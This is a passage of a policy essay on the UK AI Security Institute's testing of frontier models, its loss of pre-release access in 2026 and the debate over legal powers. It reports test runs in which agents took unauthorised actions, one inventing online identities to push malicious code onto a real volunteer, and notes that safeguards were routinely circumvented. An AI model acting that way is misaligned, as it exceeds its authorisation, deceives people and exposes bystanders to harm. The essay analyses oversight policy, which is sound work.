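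The Ada Lovelace Institute's findings also complicate its call for powers to block releases. Its researchers judged that evaluations were most workable at the time for exploring risks to inform policy, less workable for investigating a particular model or company, and least workable for mandatory testing before release. A regulator that blocked a model in 2024 would have had to defend its decision with tests that the Ada Lovelace Institute itself considered immature. This does not weaken the case for compulsory access, because investigators need access however rough their methods are. In defence of blocking powers, the Ada Lovelace Institute reasonably argued that companies had little incentive to improve the tests until a regulator could act on the results.

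### Secrecy, standards and closeness to industry

AISI published little of what it found. TIME reported that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. Ilott and Leung said AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year and that the results often contained sensitive material. AISI became more open towards the end of 2024, when it and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of o1 in December. The two institutes found that attackers could "routinely" get around the Claude model's safeguards.

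There is a good case for keeping the questions secret, and the Ada Lovelace Institute itself suggested that governments do so to stop developers from gaming the tests. Withholding whether a company fixed a problem is harder to justify, since AISI could usually disclose that without describing the weakness. Without that information, the public had no way to judge whether AISI's testing made any model safer.

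Marc Warner thought AISI was trying to do too much. His company, Faculty AI, had contracts with AISI to test whether models would break their own safety rules. In a February 2024 *Guardian* interview, which Faculty AI republished, he praised AISI's speed but warned that it could end up "on the hook" for checking every model and build up a backlog. He wanted it to set standards that other governments and companies could use in their own testing. His worry about delays was realistic, since AI companies were reportedly already pressing the government to speed up its tests. But he also had a commercial interest, because private testing firms would probably gain work if AISI left more testing to others.

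DSIT replied that governments needed to play a key role in testing and that AISI was already sharing what it learned. In 2024 AISI could hardly have written good standards without running tests itself, because nobody yet knew which methods worked. Progress on standards remained slow, and in March 2025 AISI's director still did not expect mature standards for the AI then in use (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

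In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), warned of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Computer Weekly reported that the warning covered both DSIT and AISI. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee also thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, and wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. After the government responded, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, told Donelan that ministers still needed to go further in "significant areas", including protection against capture.

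AISI had no licensing or approval decisions for companies to influence, but they could affect which models it saw, how long it had to test them and how willing it was to criticise the companies in public. TIME reported that officials believed it was far more important to keep the companies cooperative than to antagonise them. Irving told the magazine that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The checks on staff investments that DSIT had described to MPs in December could not remove this pressure, because it came from AISI's need for access.

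### Copies and variations abroad

Other governments quickly adopted the idea. By July 2024 the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France had their own institutes, and in November Ilott and Leung counted ten AISI equivalents in a new international network.

The American institute was the most similar to AISI and its most important partner. It had about a tenth of AISI's budget, according to TIME, but most of the leading developers were American companies. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, staff and access to models. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access before release, and in October President Biden instructed it to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests. TIME reported that it might be better placed than AISI to secure access on its own if it had to, although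 Donald Trump's election victory had made its future uncertain.

The European Union, by contrast, put testing inside a system of binding regulation, as the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Britain to do. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks". The Act also created an AI Office with a mandate to carry out its own evaluations.

AISI continued to work with the other institutes on testing methods. In a joint exercise on AI agents, which AISI announced in July 2025, Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. The aim was to learn how to test agents well, and the scores were secondary. American interest in the British approach also revived. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Trump administration was considering vetting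 rules for AI models that resembled it in some ways.

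## Voluntary access and the question of legal powers, 2025 to 2026

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on", which he described as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that other parts of DSIT dealt with those issues, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

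Kyle was wrong to say "always". In the founding paper, the UK government listed bias among the things AISI would test, and gave chatbots' biased advice and promotion of "skewed or radical views" as examples of harm to society. AISI had also published its own test of class bias a year before Kyle spoke. He was closer to the truth about the balance of the work, since most of AISI's published results by then concerned weapons, hacking and safeguards.

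Kyle also expanded AISI's remit. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and AISI would cooperate more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He promised that AISI would test models from any country, whether or not their developers let the public download them. Loss of control stayed in the remit, and Kyle cited the warning in Bengio's international report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

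AISI still does research on society, but its scope has narrowed. In 2025 it published a study finding that chatbots can swing people's political opinions, and in May 2026 The Star listed the manipulation of human behaviour among the main risks AISI worked on. That month AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on "societal resilience". Ministers can easily present political manipulation as a security threat because a hostile state might use it, but harms that need no attacker, such as class bias, no longer have an obvious place at AISI.

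### How far voluntary access went

The best evidence that voluntary access can work is AISI's test of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. No law required Anthropic to give AISI access, although the company stood to benefit because outside tests could support its reasons for withholding the model.

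Access also seemed broad. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters on 3 August that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could match this. A month earlier he had told Parliament, more specifically, that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Neither claim covers Chinese developers, many of whose models AISI can download, but only once they are public.

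AISI's access had also become deeper. In 2024 it had asked companies to let it test models with their safeguards switched off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes 122 such test runs in late July 2026. AISI disabled the filters that developers use to block hacking requests and gave the models internet access, to find out the most they could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer on a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

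The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the runs exposed people outside the laboratory to a risk they had not agreed to, which is a reason to put rules on government testers as well as companies.

Companies seem to act on some of AISI's findings. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Davies's statement partly answers the 2024 complaint that outsiders didn't know whether testing changed anything, but it is the testers' own account, and AISI still keeps much of its research private. The Star also reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

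### Seventeen days in autumn

In early September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The model was probably Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to certain American organisations. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the House of Commons. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also be "the source of solutions".

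On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarised what each side said:

- A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".
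- A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model.
- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it had said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible".
- OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

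The American official's claim about "every" new model is hard to reconcile with what happened in April, when AISI published its findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement. If American agencies reviewed that model first, they did so early enough not to delay AISI.

Reports differ on which models the request affected. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. He counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AISI therefore did not receive Mythos 5.1 and probably did not receive Opus 5.5. The evidence on the two OpenAI models is weaker, because it mainly shows what the White House had asked for.

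On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

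The next day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" before release. The talks had taken place at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reports of the White House request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing. If AISI began testing Opus 5.5 or the two GPT-6 models then, it did so almost three weeks after their launch.

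The founding paper had treated access as a matter between AISI and the companies. In September the obstacle was the government of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. British ministers resolved the problem fairly quickly through diplomacy, but AISI had no right of access that they could invoke, so another American request could interrupt access again.

### The argument for compulsion

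Two months before the White House request became public, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated AI regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute credited AISI with world-class technical ability, but argued that AISI's dependence on cooperation and its distance from regulators left a gap between finding a risk and preventing it.

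The campaign group ControlAI would instead make AISI the regulator, with the authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would give legal powers to the people who best understand the tests. It would also change AISI's relationship with the companies, which now share problems with testers who cannot punish them. A separate regulator would protect that relationship better, but only if AISI did not have to pass on everything it learned. Otherwise, the companies would have the same reason to be guarded.

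Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported that some members of the House of Lords had called for a different kind of power, to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. Such a power might limit the damage from a system already in use, but it would not help AISI see a model before its release.

Ministers defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law. Narayan told MPs in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. In August he told Sandle that the government would look at regulation if it seemed a better way to protect the public, and that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". That is a reasonable attitude to policy, but he did not say what would count as a failure of the voluntary system. A month later AISI lost access to at least one of the most capable models in the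 world, which seems to be such a failure.

By October his language was firmer. In his speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the story to argue that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The story is also an argument against the voluntary system, because AISI has many more experts than the inspectorate had at first, but no law to enforce. In the press release for the speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), he told companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but the decision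 remained theirs.

Four days before the speech, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Opponents of compulsion mostly fear that Britain would lose access to the models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, pointed out that the country has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones, including for defence against hackers. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures support her less than she suggests, because Britain had a 7% rate with no law on frontier AI, so other causes must explain much of it, and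 the EU's rate was only four percentage points higher despite its AI Act. A company might still delay a British launch to avoid a compulsory test, especially one with no deadline.

A second fear is the loss of goodwill, which officials were already anxious to keep in AISI's first year. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. The Mythos test shows what goodwill can achieve, but goodwill is a weaker argument since September because AISI lost access then without having threatened anyone.

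It is less clear that a British law would have prevented the September episode. The White House made a request, and a company with a legal duty to submit its models in Britain would have had a good reason to refuse. The law would help less against an order. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American company given contradictory orders by the two governments would probably obey its own and keep the model out of Britain. A power to compel access would therefore protect AISI from reluctant companies and informal pressure, but not from a determined American government.

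A law would also have to define what companies must submit. eWeek noted that a test could cover the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. In the July runs, for example, the Mythos agent could not have approached a real volunteer without internet access. If companies had to submit only the model, testers might miss the most dangerous behaviour, but requiring every product built on it would overwhelm a body of AISI's size.

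### The October clause

The government's one concrete move towards legal powers came through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 12 October Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could deal better with AI-related cyber risks and with loss of control, particularly how organisations could report near misses. The founding paper had proposed only voluntary channels for reporting harms from AI, so a legal duty to report would be a clear change.

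The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The clause would change little until ministers, after consulting industry, filled in the details through secondary legislation, meaning rules they make under an Act. The same package would limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If ministers applied that limit to reports of AI incidents, they could not share those reports with Singapore, AISI's partner since 2023.

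Smith read the clause much more broadly. In her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and so come within the bill's scope.

The two accounts are compatible, because a government can take wide powers for a narrow purpose. If Smith is right, the clause would give the British state its first compulsory means of testing a frontier model, but it would not do what the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for. On her reading, the government has power over a developer only if an essential service uses the developer's model, so the clause would not cover a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. Neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a general duty to submit models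 before release, a power to block a release or a new role for AISI. The clause would be most useful after an incident, but the access AISI had lost in September was pre-release access.

Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. MPs got a later opportunity when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. On 28 November, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

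### AISI at the end of 2026

In October 2026 Narayan said AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, over four times as many as in February 2024. AISI pays at most £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, and The Star reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

The Star reports £360 million in government support but does not give the period it covers, so the planned £60 million a year is a better guide to AISI's budget. AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, roughly an eighth as much. The American body is still better placed to get access, as events in September showed, because its government can influence the companies directly.

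AISI has moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The footer of AISI's website still lists it under DSIT, but this is probably out of date, since the government now has a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan, who has a seat in the cabinet, also issued his October statement from the Cabinet Office. Wider AI policy now comes under a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which reports directly to Burnham, much as Hogarth's taskforce did to Sunak. The move brings AISI closer to the centre of government but does not give it legal powers or independence from ministers.

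### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a warning titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham quoted the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and his office published the letter.

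The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported two of the directors' reasons. The first was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The second was that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

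AISI has good evidence for the point about safety techniques, having found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. In May it had also published a report on how well current oversight methods would hold up as models improved. The point about self-improvement is harder for AISI to check, because it concerns what companies do while developing a model, before pre-deployment testing can begin. AISI learns about this work mainly from what the companies choose to tell it.

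Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but said it was not "all doom". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to adopt a compact on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency, and his principles include independent verification of how companies develop AI. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.
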